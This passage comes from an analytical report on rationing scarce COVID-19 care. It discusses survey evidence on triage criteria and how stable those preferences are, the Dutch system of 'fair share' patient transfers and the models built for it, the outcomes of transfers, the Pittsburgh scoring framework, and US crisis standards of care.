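The two surveys' results on disability seem to conflict. Disability made almost no difference in Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, but 74% of respondents to Wilkinson and colleagues' British survey chose a patient without a disability over one with a profound learning disability. Keßler and Krumpal told respondents only that a patient had "a disability", while Wilkinson and colleagues described its severity and effect on daily life. For milder disabilities, about as many British respondents chose to toss a coin as chose the less disabled patient. If a planner took a weight for disability from either survey, it would mostly reflect how that survey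 described the disability.

Researchers also influence survey answers by choosing which traits to include. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* instead asked 525 British adults to name the traits that should count. They most often named age, general health, prospect of recovery, severity of symptoms and having dependants. Triage guidelines seldom take dependants into account.

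#### How divided is the public?

*Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Awad, Bago and colleagues, 2022) found much deeper disagreement. The researchers surveyed national samples of 1,000 people in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, and 7,599 volunteers in 20 countries. Participants rated five criteria for allocating ventilators (prognosis, age, quality of life, and past and future work against the virus) and two methods that ignore all five: a lottery and first come, first served. Awad and colleagues counted a criterion as accepted if the person rated it above both methods.

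In the national samples, the largest group (23% to 35%) accepted none of the five criteria, and the next largest (12% to 23%) accepted all of them. The group that accepted none mostly wanted first come, first served, which averaged between 50 and 66 out of 100, while the lottery averaged between 13 and 19.

The definition of acceptance probably makes the split look sharper than it is. Participants accept a criterion only if they rate it above first come, first served, so someone who gives first come, first served 90 points will usually reject all five criteria, and someone who gives it 5 will usually accept them all. Prognosis was the least divisive criterion overall, and French and Japanese participants who rejected it still rated it above the midpoint of the scale.

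Support for first come, first served also depends on how researchers ask. Keßler and Krumpal's participants rated it 3.3 out of 6, compared with 5.0 for favouring the best prognosis and 2.4 for a lottery. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) found, in a survey of 1,868 Americans about general principles, support for saving the most lives and for helping the worst off, but not for treating patients in order of arrival. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that some people endorse treating the sickest first because they believe the sickest patients benefit most, which is often untrue.

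Support for giving healthcare workers priority shows a similar pattern. Few people supported it in Awad and colleagues' study, which asked them to rate it as a general criterion, but a majority did in the British study, which used it to choose between two otherwise similar patients. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the public would accept it as a tie-breaker, but not that it should outrank a better prognosis.

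### The same question on another day

A weight estimated from one session is useful only if people would give similar answers later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people would not recognise them.

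People went against their own usual choice 1% of the time or less on the three pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause. They changed their minds most often when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally.

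Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers to repeated questions, depending on how many traits conflicted. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave each trait in each session. Some people came to rely more on the trait they already considered most important. Others kept shifting weight from one trait to another, and models trained on their earlier answers mostly became less accurate over time.

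How much this matters depends on whether the changes are random. If 54% of people really favour one patient and everyone departs from their own view 13.6% of the time, 52.9% of all answers will favour that patient, because the departures on each side nearly cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues recorded this split on one pair and doubted that the majority was real. Random changes of this kind would shrink a majority without reversing it, so the small sample is the greater worry. With about 50 people, chance could easily turn a real minority of 46% into an apparent majority of 53%.

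Averaging cannot remove changes that are not random. Someone who uses fewer traits in the fifth session may be tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or may have worked out what they think by making choices, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues found that they could not distinguish between these explanations using records of choices alone, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

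The problem is worst for the questions that are most informative about a weight. Knowing that someone prefers policy 1 to policy 4 does little to narrow down where their *w* lies between 0 and 0.5. A close call would locate it more exactly, but people change their answers most on close calls. Johnston and colleagues' method allows for random slips around fixed weights during one sitting, but not for a change of mind a week later.

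Small changes in the weight given to fairness can also have large effects on an allocation, because a model with a linear penalty switches abruptly from one plan to another at a critical weight. If repeated surveys put the public's weight sometimes below that point and sometimes above it, the hospital could not use them to choose between the plans. Modellers should therefore run the model across the whole range of estimated weights and check whether the plan changes. If it does, the decision needs a justification other than the surveys.

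### Combining people who disagree

A hospital can follow only one policy at a time, even if a survey produces a different recommendation for every participant. The project behind Johnston and colleagues' 2023 experiment, described in the USC Center for AI in Society's *Fairness and Efficiency in the Allocation of Scarce Healthcare Resources*, planned to elicit people's preferences and combine them, but the experiment only elicited them.

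The choice of policy can depend on how people's views are combined. Suppose 60% of people care only about efficiency (*w* = 0) and 40% only about fairness (*w* = 1). In a majority vote, policy 1 from the earlier table beats each of the others, giving the majority 100 points of utility and the minority none. Averaging the weights instead gives *w* = 0.4, and policy 2 scores highest, with 80 points for the majority and 50 for the minority. Under a max-min rule applied to the two groups, policies 2 and 3 would tie, since the worse-off group gets 50 points from each. A modeller who consults the public to avoid choosing between the sum and max-min therefore still has to choose between them when combining people's opinions.

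One weakness of averaging is that nobody in this example holds the average weight of 0.4. Averaging also assumes that one person's points of satisfaction are comparable with another's, which Nash designed his bargaining solution to avoid.

Majority voting can fail to produce an answer when there are several criteria. Suppose a third of people rank prognosis first, youth second and healthcare work third. Another third rank youth first, then healthcare work, then prognosis, and the rest rank healthcare work first, then prognosis, then youth. Two-thirds then prefer prognosis to youth, two-thirds prefer youth to healthcare work, and two-thirds prefer healthcare work to prognosis. Each criterion loses to another, so if people vote on two at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes.

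Pooling everyone's answers into one model smooths out individual inconsistency, but Boerstler and colleagues warn that it can also dilute minority opinions. In Keswani and colleagues' study, a language model trained on pooled answers predicted individuals' choices less accurately than models trained on each person's own. The pooled and personal models were of different types, so pooling may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the evidence that people weigh the same traits differently.

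Awad and colleagues suggest looking for criteria that few people reject and that even those people rate fairly highly. Prognosis does best by that test, and priority for healthcare workers does badly in many countries. A hospital that needs cooperation during a crisis may do better to look for a rule that opponents could tolerate than for everyone's favourite. The test can identify which criteria to include, but not how to weight them. A group that cannot agree on weights could use reserves instead.

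### Should public opinion decide?

The main argument for following public opinion is that allocation decisions can affect whether members of the public live or die. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, argue that ethicists can offer guidance, but that legitimate decisions also require knowing what the public considers fair. Keßler and Krumpal add that in a democracy the views of expert ethicists should be open to public debate. A more practical argument is that a rule people regard as biased may damage staff morale and trust in hospitals when both are already under strain.

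However, most respondents have never had to consider whether a rule is workable or how it would affect people unlike themselves. Their answers may rest on factual mistakes, and the support for treating the sickest first may be an example. A majority can also be wrong about a minority's claims. The preference for patients without a profound learning disability came from a sample representative of the British population in age, sex, income and education, but its popularity does not rule out discrimination.

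Answers also depend on the point of view that researchers ask people to take. Wilkinson and colleagues asked respondents to choose a policy knowing that a relative would need a ventilator, but not whether the relative's chances would be good or poor. Behind this version of the veil of ignorance, 90% chose to favour patients with the better prognosis. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite an American study in which older people did not favour younger patients at first, but did after imagining that they might be either the older or the younger patient. Supporters of the veil would call the second answer fairer, but a researcher who prefers it is taking a position on what fairness requires as well as reporting opinion.

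Hardly any of the survey researchers want public opinion to settle how hospitals allocate resources. Awad and colleagues suggest that officials could let public preferences decide when experts see merit in both options, and could prepare especially careful arguments for any criterion the public dislikes. Wilkinson and colleagues think a factor deserves strong consideration when both ethical argument and public opinion support it. Prognosis has both kinds of support, while a pure lottery has ethical defenders but little public support. Age is harder to judge because the public supports using it more clearly than many ethicists and guidelines do.

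These uses leave someone else to set the exact weight, which seems right because the answers depend so much on wording, sample and day. They also don't show whether a rule achieves what the public asked for. Participants in community forums held in Maryland between 2012 and 2014 favoured saving the most lives and the most life-years, with some unease about taking ventilators away. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the state's COVID-19 guidance drew on those views. But in Herington and colleagues' replay, Maryland's rule saved fewer lives than any other rule except a lottery.

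## How the Netherlands shared patients between hospitals

Dutch hospitals applied a fairness rule every day for much of the pandemic. Each region, and each hospital within it, agreed to care for a set portion of COVID-19 patients, called its "fair share". Ambulances moved patients out of hospitals that exceeded their share. The hospitals' own networks negotiated the rule rather than taking it from a survey or an optimisation model, although a research group built such a model for the same task.

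### When phone calls stopped working

Before the pandemic, a Dutch doctor who had no bed for a patient phoned other hospitals, starting with the nearest, until one agreed to take the patient. *Managing Hospital Capacity* (De Koning, Boogers and colleagues, 2022) points out that this works while only one hospital is full. When a whole region is full, doctors spend an enormous amount of time searching for a bed.

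Carnival parties had spread the virus quickly through the south of the Netherlands, and by the second week of March 2020 hospitals there had more patients than they could handle. Doctors phoned colleagues in the north to find beds, but according to Wallenburg, Helderman and colleagues (2021), in *Unmasking a health care system*, too many patients soon needed one at the same time. The country also had only about 1,150 regular intensive-care beds, or 6.7 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 33.4 per 100,000 in Germany.

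On March 21, the national network of acute-care regions set up the Landelijk Centrum Patiënten Spreiding (LCPS), a national centre for spreading patients between hospitals. It did this almost overnight, with help from the army. *Experience of the Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Patient Care in the Amsterdam Region* (Berkeveld, Mikdad and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system worked. A crisis coordinator at each hospital reported free beds several times a day. A regional coordinator looked for a bed within the region and, after finding one, put the sending and receiving doctors in touch. If the region had no room, the LCPS asked the other regions. In its first two months the centre arranged 707 transfers between regions, and some patients went to Germany.

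Hospitals that share beds also need fewer of them in normal times, because they rarely all fill up at once. Dijkstra (2021), in *Eerlijke toewijzing van patiënten aan Intensive Care* ("Fair allocation of patients to intensive care"), presents figures from an older study of four hospitals around Rotterdam. To turn away no more than 1% of the region's emergency patients, the hospitals would need 18 reserved beds if each kept its own, but only 11 if they shared them. With 11 shared beds, the hospitals together would turn away 0.8%, but two of them would turn away about 2%, more than twice their rate with separate beds. A region that shares beds therefore still has to decide how evenly to spread refusals among its hospitals.

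### What counted as a fair share

In the first wave, coordinators sent patients wherever there were empty beds. The LCPS closed in early summer and reopened in mid-October 2020 with the aim of giving each region its fair share of COVID-19 patients. The regions had agreed to this so that all of them could keep as much ordinary care going as possible.

The LCPS also gained the power to make unwilling hospitals accept patients. Hospitals had reason to resist because COVID-19 patients often spent weeks in intensive care, were not covered by existing agreements with insurers, and displaced the regular treatment that brought in most of a hospital's income. Managers also worried about permanently losing ordinary patients to a neighbouring hospital that kept treating them. Wallenburg and colleagues report that generous settlements from insurers ended most of the disputes over extra costs. Everyone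 in the Netherlands must have health insurance, which removed one reason some American hospitals had refused transfers.

Each region's fair share followed its regular intensive-care capacity:

fair share = COVID-19 patients nationwide × region's regular beds / all regular beds.

The West-Netherlands region, which includes Leiden, had 99 of the 1,150 beds, or 8.6%. With 500 COVID-19 patients in intensive care nationwide, its fair share would have been 43. Dividing patients by population would have given nearly the same share, 44, because the region's 1.5 million people were about 8.7% of the country's population. The choice between beds and population matters more when regions have different numbers of beds per person. In an invented example, two regions have a million people each, but the first has 100 regular beds and the second has 50. Sixty people fall ill and need intensive care, 15 in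 the first region and 45 in the second.

| Basis for dividing patients | Patients in first / second region | Share of regular beds they take | Patients moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they fell ill | 15 / 45 | 15% / 90% | 0 |
| Population | 30 / 30 | 30% / 60% | 15 |
| Regular capacity | 40 / 20 | 40% / 40% | 25 |

The capacity rule leaves both regions with the same proportion of beds for other patients, but it moves the most patients. Emanuel and Persad had criticised dividing supplies by population because it ignores where the sick people are. The Dutch rule avoids this problem by moving patients rather than beds. Local need determines the total number of patients, who are then divided between regions according to capacity.

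Using regular capacity, rather than the beds a hospital had set aside for COVID-19, also prevented hospitals from reducing their share by opening fewer COVID-19 beds. But the rule builds on the existing distribution of beds, and the Netherlands had concentrated intensive care in larger hospitals to control costs and raise quality. So a region with few beds per person sends more of its residents away, and a region with many has to postpone more of its own operations.

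Regions could divide their portion differently among their hospitals. *Patient coordination during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Amsterdam region* (Berkeveld, Rhebergen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a hospital's share there depended on its size, catchment area and specialist expertise. If one hospital had 25 patients and a share of 30, while another had 20 and a share of 15, coordinators would aim to move five patients from the second to the first. They then checked by phone for problems the count had missed, such as a crowded emergency department, a staff shortage or a ward closed by an outbreak of resistant bacteria. They could occasionally excuse a hospital below its share from taking more patients. The fair share was therefore a default rather than a strict constraint.

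### A model that looks three days ahead

*Dynamic fair balancing of COVID-19 patients over hospitals* (Dijkstra, Baas and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that considers which hospital will run out of beds tomorrow, because a count of today's patients does not show this. The model uses one method to divide patients within a region and another to move them between regions.

Both methods start with a model that predicts new admissions from infection figures and then simulates how long patients will stay and how many will move between an ordinary ward and intensive care. Running the simulation many times gives the probability that a hospital will exceed its COVID-19 capacity over the next few days.

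For each hospital *h*, the computer then finds the largest fraction of the region's new patients that the hospital could take while keeping the risk acceptable. A conference poster, *Fair Balancing of COVID-19 Patients over Hospitals* by Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues, gives the rule in a form equivalent to this:

*m*ₕ = the largest fraction for which the ward and the intensive-care unit each stay within capacity with probability at least αₕ,

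hospital *h*'s share = *m*ₕ / (sum of all the *m*ₕ).

In an example from Dijkstra's talk, the chance of overcrowding over three days had to stay below 10% (α = 90%). If three hospitals could safely take 70%, 40% and 30% of new patients, the total would be 140%, so their shares are scaled down proportionally to 50%, 29% and 21%. If the first hospital's patients then recover more slowly than expected and it can safely take only 30%, the shares become 30%, 40% and 30%.

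Each hospital therefore takes the same fraction of the most it could safely handle, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea applied to a burden instead of a benefit. But the safe maximum depends on how many beds a hospital makes available for COVID-19, so a hospital could lower its share by offering fewer. If the safe fractions add up to less than 100%, dividing by their sum assigns every hospital more than its safe maximum, and the region has to send patients elsewhere.

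The method for moving patients between regions is a stochastic program, an optimisation model that chooses a plan by testing it against many possible futures. It decides how many ward and intensive-care patients each region should send to each of the others. The plan must resolve current shortages. The program is also designed to balance spare beds across regions, relative to each region's size, and to avoid decisions that will force more transfers later.

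Dijkstra and colleagues tested both methods on data from November 8, 2020 to January 7, 2021. Among three hospitals in the west, the changing division needed fewer emergency extra beds per day than fixed shares, and the number varied less. Across four regions, the stochastic program moved as many patients as a simple rule that sent them to any region with free beds, but more of the moved patients stayed within a pair of neighbouring regions. Shorter journeys are a benefit, but the comparison used simulated plans.

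Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units*, report that several Dutch hospitals used the forecast during the second wave. The balancing rules seem not to have been used in practice. The University of Twente's *Code for paper Dynamic fair balancing of COVID-19 patients over hospitals* (2024) describes the research as a simulation study, and the published accounts of the LCPS and the two regions describe coordinators working from bed counts, fair shares and phone calls. The LCPS had its own forecasts and a matching system.

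The group's later work has influenced the plans of one regional acute-care network, Acute Zorg Euregio. The network had intended to open a pandemic unit, meaning that one hospital would take all the region's infectious patients until it was full. *A stochastic programming approach for dynamic allocation of bed capacity* (Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) compared this plan with one in which hospitals decide together each day which rooms to open and where to send patients. Sharing patients did considerably better in the simulation, and the network concluded that it would prefer sharing in a new pandemic.

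Akbari-Moghaddam, Down and colleagues (2025) note in *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning* that adopting such a model requires central coordination and real-time control over transfers, as well as good forecasts. The newborn intensive-care units they studied in Calgary had neither the coordination nor the control. The Netherlands had set up much of both by the autumn of 2020.

### What happened in two regions

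The coordinators in West-Netherlands, who served seven hospitals, received 2,434 transfer requests between March 2020 and December 2021. They arranged 1,720 transfers, including 554 of intensive-care patients. About half of the patients (830) moved to another hospital in the region, 733 left the region and 157 came in from elsewhere.

When the national agreement took effect in September 2020, the region had more than twice its fair share of intensive-care patients. By February 2021, its load had converged with the other regions'. De Koning and colleagues call this a direct effect of the transfers. The region sent out several times as many patients as it took in, which must have helped. But the measure compares the region with the rest of the country, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat without any transfers if infections rose later in other regions.

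De Koning and colleagues also report that the region's intensive-care occupancy never exceeded its 99 regular beds after the first wave. Their graph plots only COVID-19 patients against that limit, so it does not show how many beds were left for other patients.

Figures for two hospitals from October 2020 to March 2021 show in more detail how the burden was distributed. One hospital served a densely populated urban area with relatively low vaccination rates, and the other was a specialised teaching hospital that received many of the region's transfers.

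| Hospital | Regular intensive-care beds | Average COVID-19 patients | Estimated average without transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban hospital | 20 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| Teaching hospital | 28 | 15.1 | 10.5 |

Without transfers, COVID-19 patients would have filled an estimated 64% of the urban hospital's regular beds and 38% of the teaching hospital's. With transfers, the figures were 43% and 54%. De Koning and colleagues explain that the teaching hospital could take the heavier load because it could postpone many semi-urgent procedures and call on teachers and students to help. The people whose procedures it postponed bore part of the burden of relieving the urban hospital, but they are not included in a count of COVID-19 patients.

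De Koning and colleagues estimated occupancy without transfers by assuming that every transferred patient would have stayed in intensive care for another 11 days, and adding those days to the actual occupancy. They had no similar region without a coordination centre to compare with, and nobody knows what the urban hospital would have done on its own. Its doctors might have found some beds by phone, or it might have turned ambulances away. If the extra stay were 8 days, the estimate would fall from 12.8 to 11.6 patients, and at 17 days it would rise to 15.1. De Koning and colleagues report that the difference from the actual occupancy of 8.5 is statistically significant, but their method could only produce a higher number because it added days to the actual occupancy.

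The 2025 Amsterdam study used a more elaborate method. Berkeveld and colleagues simulated the region's 11 hospitals with separate queues, so that each hospital had to treat everyone who arrived there, then compared the results with what happened under coordination. They measured utilisation, the hours that patients occupied COVID-19 beds divided by the hours those beds were available.

The results for January to April 2021, when coordinators arranged 1,213 transfers, strongly favour coordination. Without coordination, eight of the 11 hospitals would have needed more intensive-care beds than they had, but utilisation at those eight was instead between 77% and 88%. The academic hospital took much of the excess demand, which raised its utilisation from 30% to 92%. More than half of the transfers went to other regions, so relieving Amsterdam's hospitals also depended on free beds elsewhere.

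The 528 transfers from August to November 2021 had mixed results. Coordination lowered intensive-care utilisation at the four hospitals that would have exceeded their capacity without it, but three of them remained above 100%, and utilisation at a small hospital rose from 99% to 105%. On the ordinary wards, utilisation fell from 177% to 132% at one large hospital but rose from 108% to 137% at the academic hospital. Berkeveld and colleagues note that national transfers were impossible for the first half of this period. Hospitals also needed two or three days to open extra beds, while transfers continued around the clock.

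The simulation probably overstates the benefit of coordination, because it gives each hospital the average number of COVID-19 beds it actually had open, and hospitals opened those beds knowing that they would have to share patients. The academic hospital kept about 31 intensive-care beds for COVID-19 in early 2021. If it had expected only its own patients, it would presumably have opened fewer, and its utilisation would have been higher than 30%. Smaller hospitals might have opened more. The results are also averages over four months, so they can't show how often a hospital ran out of beds.

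### When staff kept a patient back

A fair share determines how many patients a hospital should send away, but not which patients. In West-Netherlands, coordinators generally considered a transfer safe if the patient's need for oxygen had been stable for more than two hours. They sent people who might need an artificial lung to a hospital that had one, and preferred transplant centres for people with a donated organ.

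For *Assembling care* (2022), Kuijper, Felder and colleagues spent about 48 hours observing nurse coordinators at two hospitals and 24 hours observing work at the LCPS between November 2020 and February 2021. The coordinators entered patients into the LCPS's matching system, which showed where beds were free. LCPS staff then arranged the transfer.

One coordinator, whom the study calls Tim, was about to enter a patient who met the criteria for transfer when he saw that her partner was in hospital too. He rang the ward, and a nurse told him the patient did not mind being moved. He started typing, then stopped and rang again to ask whether there was really no other option, since her file already mentioned aftercare. After a minute or two he learned that she could stay. She had not been given extra oxygen. Tim told the researcher that sending her away was "just not friendly".

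The hospital had little capacity left, so keeping her went against the system's figures. This probably did little harm to other patients, because she seemed close to going home and her bed would soon have been free. Tim also acted on facts that the bed count did not include. A model could include some of them, for instance through a rule against separating couples, but nobody can list every such fact in advance. But when hospitals rely on staff for these decisions, similar patients may be treated differently. Another coordinator might not have noticed the partner, or might have accepted the ward's first answer.

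Nurses at the LCPS made similar checks. One nurse, who described himself as the last checkpoint, was arranging transport for a COVID-19 patient who had also had a brain haemorrhage. He wanted to know whether the patient could swallow and speak, and how much the patient weighed, before choosing an ambulance.

Doctors could also stop a transfer. In West-Netherlands the receiving doctor had to approve each one, and in the Amsterdam region the treating doctor had the final say during the first wave. Of the 2,434 requests in West-Netherlands, 714 did not lead to a transfer. Coordinators judged 180 of those unsafe, and the other 534 were cancelled. De Koning and colleagues do not break down the cancellations by reason, so the number of patients who stayed for reasons like Tim's is unknown.

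### What a transfer cost the patient

*Characteristics and outcome of COVID-19 patients admitted to the ICU* (Dongelmans, Termorshuizen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 32.3% of Dutch COVID-19 intensive-care patients moved to another unit in the first wave, 27.6% in the second and 23.8% in the third. Moving a patient on a ventilator carries risks, including changes in blood pressure, infection and interrupted treatment.

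The available evidence does not show that transferred patients died more often. *Inter-hospital ICU-to-ICU transfer of critically ill COVID-19 patients* (Brock, Lux and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies from seven countries. In the most informative, a Dutch national study, 26.8% of the 2,814 transferred patients died, compared with 27.6% of the 7,395 who were not transferred. After adjustment, the risk of death was almost identical (a ratio of 0.99, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.08).

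These comparisons are difficult because a patient has to survive long enough to be transferred, which makes transfer look safer than it is. The Dutch study corrected for this, but most of the others did so only partly or not at all. Doctors also chose patients they thought could travel. Brock and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and the Dutch study's margin of error includes an 8% higher risk. Transferred patients in the Dutch study typically spent 18 days in intensive care, compared with 10 for the rest. This does not prove the transfers delayed recovery, since people who stay longer have more time to be transferred.

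French data show how much the selection of patients for transfer can affect the figures. France moved selected patients out of overwhelmed areas in the first wave, and *Impact of ICU transfers on the mortality rate of patients with COVID-19* counted 2,228 who moved and 15,303 who did not. About 13% of French intensive-care patients moved, a far smaller share than in the Netherlands, though the two countries' records may not count transfers in the same way. The transferred patients died less often than the others, and those who travelled more than 200 kilometres had the lowest risk of death. Doctors probably picked the most stable patients for the longest trips, since a long journey is unlikely to protect anyone.

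Mortality figures also don't show how transfers affected families. In *Experiences of Inter-Hospital Transfers (IHT) by Patients and Relatives*, based on French interviews about the first wave, all interviewees stressed the need for accurate and timely information, and the emergency had left no time to involve patients in the decision. The researchers suggest warning families early that a transfer is possible. Distance was a greater obstacle for relatives who were ill themselves. In a Dutch survey, *Support for relatives in the intensive care unit*, 40.1% of the relatives of COVID-19 patients were infected themselves during the patient's stay.

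Some patients had to travel twice. Of the 130 transfers that Amsterdam's coordinators handled in the first wave, 20 took patients back to their original hospital after demand had fallen. Each transfer also took an ambulance and its crew away from other patients.

Transferred patients bore these burdens, while much of the benefit went to people who later found a bed free. None of the mortality studies measures that benefit, because they compare transferred patients with those who stayed, and both groups were in a system that was transferring patients. An optimisation model can penalise each transfer, as the New Jersey model did slightly, or the distance travelled, as the Dutch model did, but neither penalty depends on whether a patient's family can make the journey.

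## Frameworks and lotteries used for patients

Under American plans, too, hospitals were to rank patients for ventilators only after they had opened all the beds they could and other hospitals had no room for transfers. By May 2020, 26 states had published detailed rules for that ranking, according to *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*. Hospitals seem to have hardly ever used these rules. Formal rules had more influence on the allocation of scarce drugs and vaccines, which states and hospitals divided by request, formula and lottery.

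### The Pittsburgh points system

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) combines two aims, saving lives and fair access, in a single score. A triage team that is not treating the patients works out each score, and the patients with the lowest scores get beds and ventilators first. The version of April 2021 has these criteria:

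| Criterion | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital | 1 point below 25%, 2 points at 25–49%, 3 points at 50–75%, 4 points above 75% |
| Death expected within a year from an end-stage condition | 4 points added |
| Essential worker in a high-risk job | 1 point subtracted |
| Home in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood | 1 point subtracted |
| Youth | Breaks ties |

The Pittsburgh team suggests using a severity score called LAPS2 to predict hospital survival. They prefer it to SOFA, which predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly and overstated the risk to Black patients.

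Under the near-term criterion, doctors judge case by case whether a patient would die within a year even after surviving the acute illness. After consulting disability experts, the team left out any list of qualifying conditions because hospitals might have applied it as a blanket rule. The four points for meeting this criterion outweigh any difference in hospital survival. A patient with an 80% chance of leaving hospital alive and an end-stage condition scores 5, while one with a 20% chance and no such condition scores 4. Life expectancy beyond one year has no effect, so a patient expected to live three more years ranks equally with one expected to live 30.

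Essential workers include grocery clerks, farm workers, cleaners and bus drivers as well as hospital staff. Emanuel and colleagues favoured health workers because other people's survival depends on them. The Pittsburgh team argued instead from reciprocity, saying that society owes treatment to people who accepted a higher risk of infection on its behalf. They also expected that giving these workers priority would narrow racial gaps, since the essential workers who caught COVID-19 were disproportionately from minorities.

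The framework corrects for structural disadvantage using the Area Deprivation Index, a US score of neighbourhood disadvantage built from 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and housing. It uses a ten-level version of the index, and patients at levels 8, 9 and 10 qualify for the correction. Staff can look up a home address in under a minute. The team saw major legal and political barriers to using a patient's race.

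Age is used only to break ties between patients' scores. The argument is that people who die young are the worst off, because they have had the least chance to live through life's stages. The team does not define how large the age difference must be, and says in one place that scores must be identical and in another that they need only be similar. If age does not break the tie, a random draw is used.

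No patient is excluded in advance. Leaders decide at least twice a day which scores are low enough for treatment, based on the supply and the patients they expect. The triage team withdraws a ventilator only if the patient is clearly deteriorating and someone else is waiting. A patient who is stable but not improving, the kind who often lost a ventilator in the replays of New York's rule, would presumably keep it. A family can appeal an initial refusal only by claiming an error in the score or a tiebreaker. Appeals against a withdrawal go to an independent committee of at least three people.

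### One point for a disadvantaged neighbourhood

Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. Neither is an essential worker or has an end-stage condition.

| | Woman of 70 | Man of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of dying in hospital | 40% | 55% |
| Points for that risk | 2 | 3 |
| Neighbourhood's level on the Area Deprivation Index | 3 | 9 |
| Correction | 0 | −1 |
| Score | 2 | 2 |

Without the correction, the woman has the lower score and gets the ventilator. With it, the two tie, and the man gets the ventilator because he is younger. If he were also a bus driver, his score would be 1 and he would go first whatever his age.

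If both patients would die without the ventilator, the correction lowers the expected number of survivors from 0.60 to 0.45. Whether that loss is real depends on whether the score overstates the man's risk or he is in fact sicker, the same question as with the Yale scores. The Pittsburgh team cites both problems as reasons for the correction, but each problem justifies a correction of a different size, and a patient's address does not show which one applies.

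The wide bands also make the correction uneven. Patients with risks of 49% and 50% are one point apart, and so are patients with risks of 26% and 74%. The same deduction can therefore create a tie between patients whose chances are almost equal or differ by nearly 50 percentage points. Most respondents to Wilkinson and colleagues' survey favoured the patient with the better prognosis even when the gap was much smaller.

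The correction can also lose its effect if hospitals sort the scores into three colour groups (1–3, 4–5 and 6–8), which the team allows, instead of using each score separately. The woman and the man above are then in the top group with or without the correction. Deducting one point moves a patient up a group only from a score of 4 or 6, and among patients without an end-stage condition, only those with a risk above 75% score 4. The team also gives the range of scores as 1 to 8, although someone with 1 point who qualifies for a deduction should have 0. If hospitals treat 1 as the minimum, the correction does not help disadvantaged patients with the best prospects.

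Oregon's health authority had proposed using the Area Deprivation Index in triage. In August 2021, a group of hospitals including Providence and Kaiser Permanente wrote to ask how to do this. OPB (2021), the state's public broadcaster, reported that they never got an answer.

### Where states declared a crisis

Nine American states declared crisis standards of care during the pandemic, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a review by the US government's information service for health emergencies. The other 41 states and the District of Columbia did not, although at least 39 of those 42 had crisis conditions at some point. In 11 states, hospitals or their association declared a crisis without a state declaration.

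The count depends on what qualifies as a declaration. *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*, from the association of state health officials (ASTHO), lists only Arizona and New Mexico for 2020. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022) also includes an April 2020 emergency order from New Hampshire. The table combines some of the Network's entries with announcements by Idaho and Alaska.

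| State | Formal steps |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | April 17, 2020: order to adopt and activate the state plan |
| Arizona | June 26, 2020: activation, with use left to hospitals |
| New Mexico | December 10, 2020, and again on October 25, 2021 |
| Idaho | September 6, 2021, in the north; September 16, 2021, statewide; January 24, 2022, in three southern districts |
| Alaska | October 2, 2021, for 20 health care facilities |
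| Colorado | November 9, 2021, for hospital staffing; January 7, 2022, for ambulance services |

Idaho came closest to the situation planners had imagined. When the state first activated its crisis standards of care, only four of its 400 staffed intensive-care beds for adults were free, Boise State Public Radio (2021) reported. A hospital in Coeur d'Alene had requested the activation, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho activates Crisis Standards of Care in North Idaho*. Ten days later another hospital system, St. Luke's, asked the state to extend it. Idaho's plan included priority scores for patients, but the department left each hospital to apply the standards as needed under its own policies. Hospitals that were coping did not have to change anything.

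In a similar announcement, *Alaska activates the State's Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), the Alaska Department of Health and Social Services cited shortages of dialysis, oxygen and staff, and difficulty moving patients out of rural communities. Activation gave hospitals access to the state's guidance and some protection from lawsuits, but doctors and hospitals still made decisions about individual patients.

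### Rationing without a score

A state could therefore issue a declaration without anyone ranking patients. ASPR TRACIE found that state plans had concentrated on triage for critical care but that such triage was "never systematically required". In *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, an Idaho clinician who worked under the state's declaration said that the hospital never activated its triage committee and that beds went to whoever came first or happened to phone when one opened.

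Clinicians in the same study described other decisions that amounted to rationing, though many avoided the word. A California doctor stopped offering short trials of dialysis to patients who were unlikely to benefit, because each trial could delay someone else's treatment by hours. A Minnesota doctor with two patients waiting for one place in a long-term hospital gave it, without much deliberation, to the one who was about 50 rather than the 80-year-old. Staff in Idaho, who had not been told to do otherwise, attempted resuscitation on everyone who wanted it, whatever the prognosis, even though adrenaline was running short.

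These interviews covered 23 clinicians, only four of them in Idaho, so they cannot rule out that some hospitals used a score, and Walsh and colleagues mention one such case in New York City. Still, the interviews are consistent with the government review and the National Academy of Medicine paper. Most likely, hospitals very rarely used scores to decide who got a ventilator, and doctors rationed other kinds of care informally.

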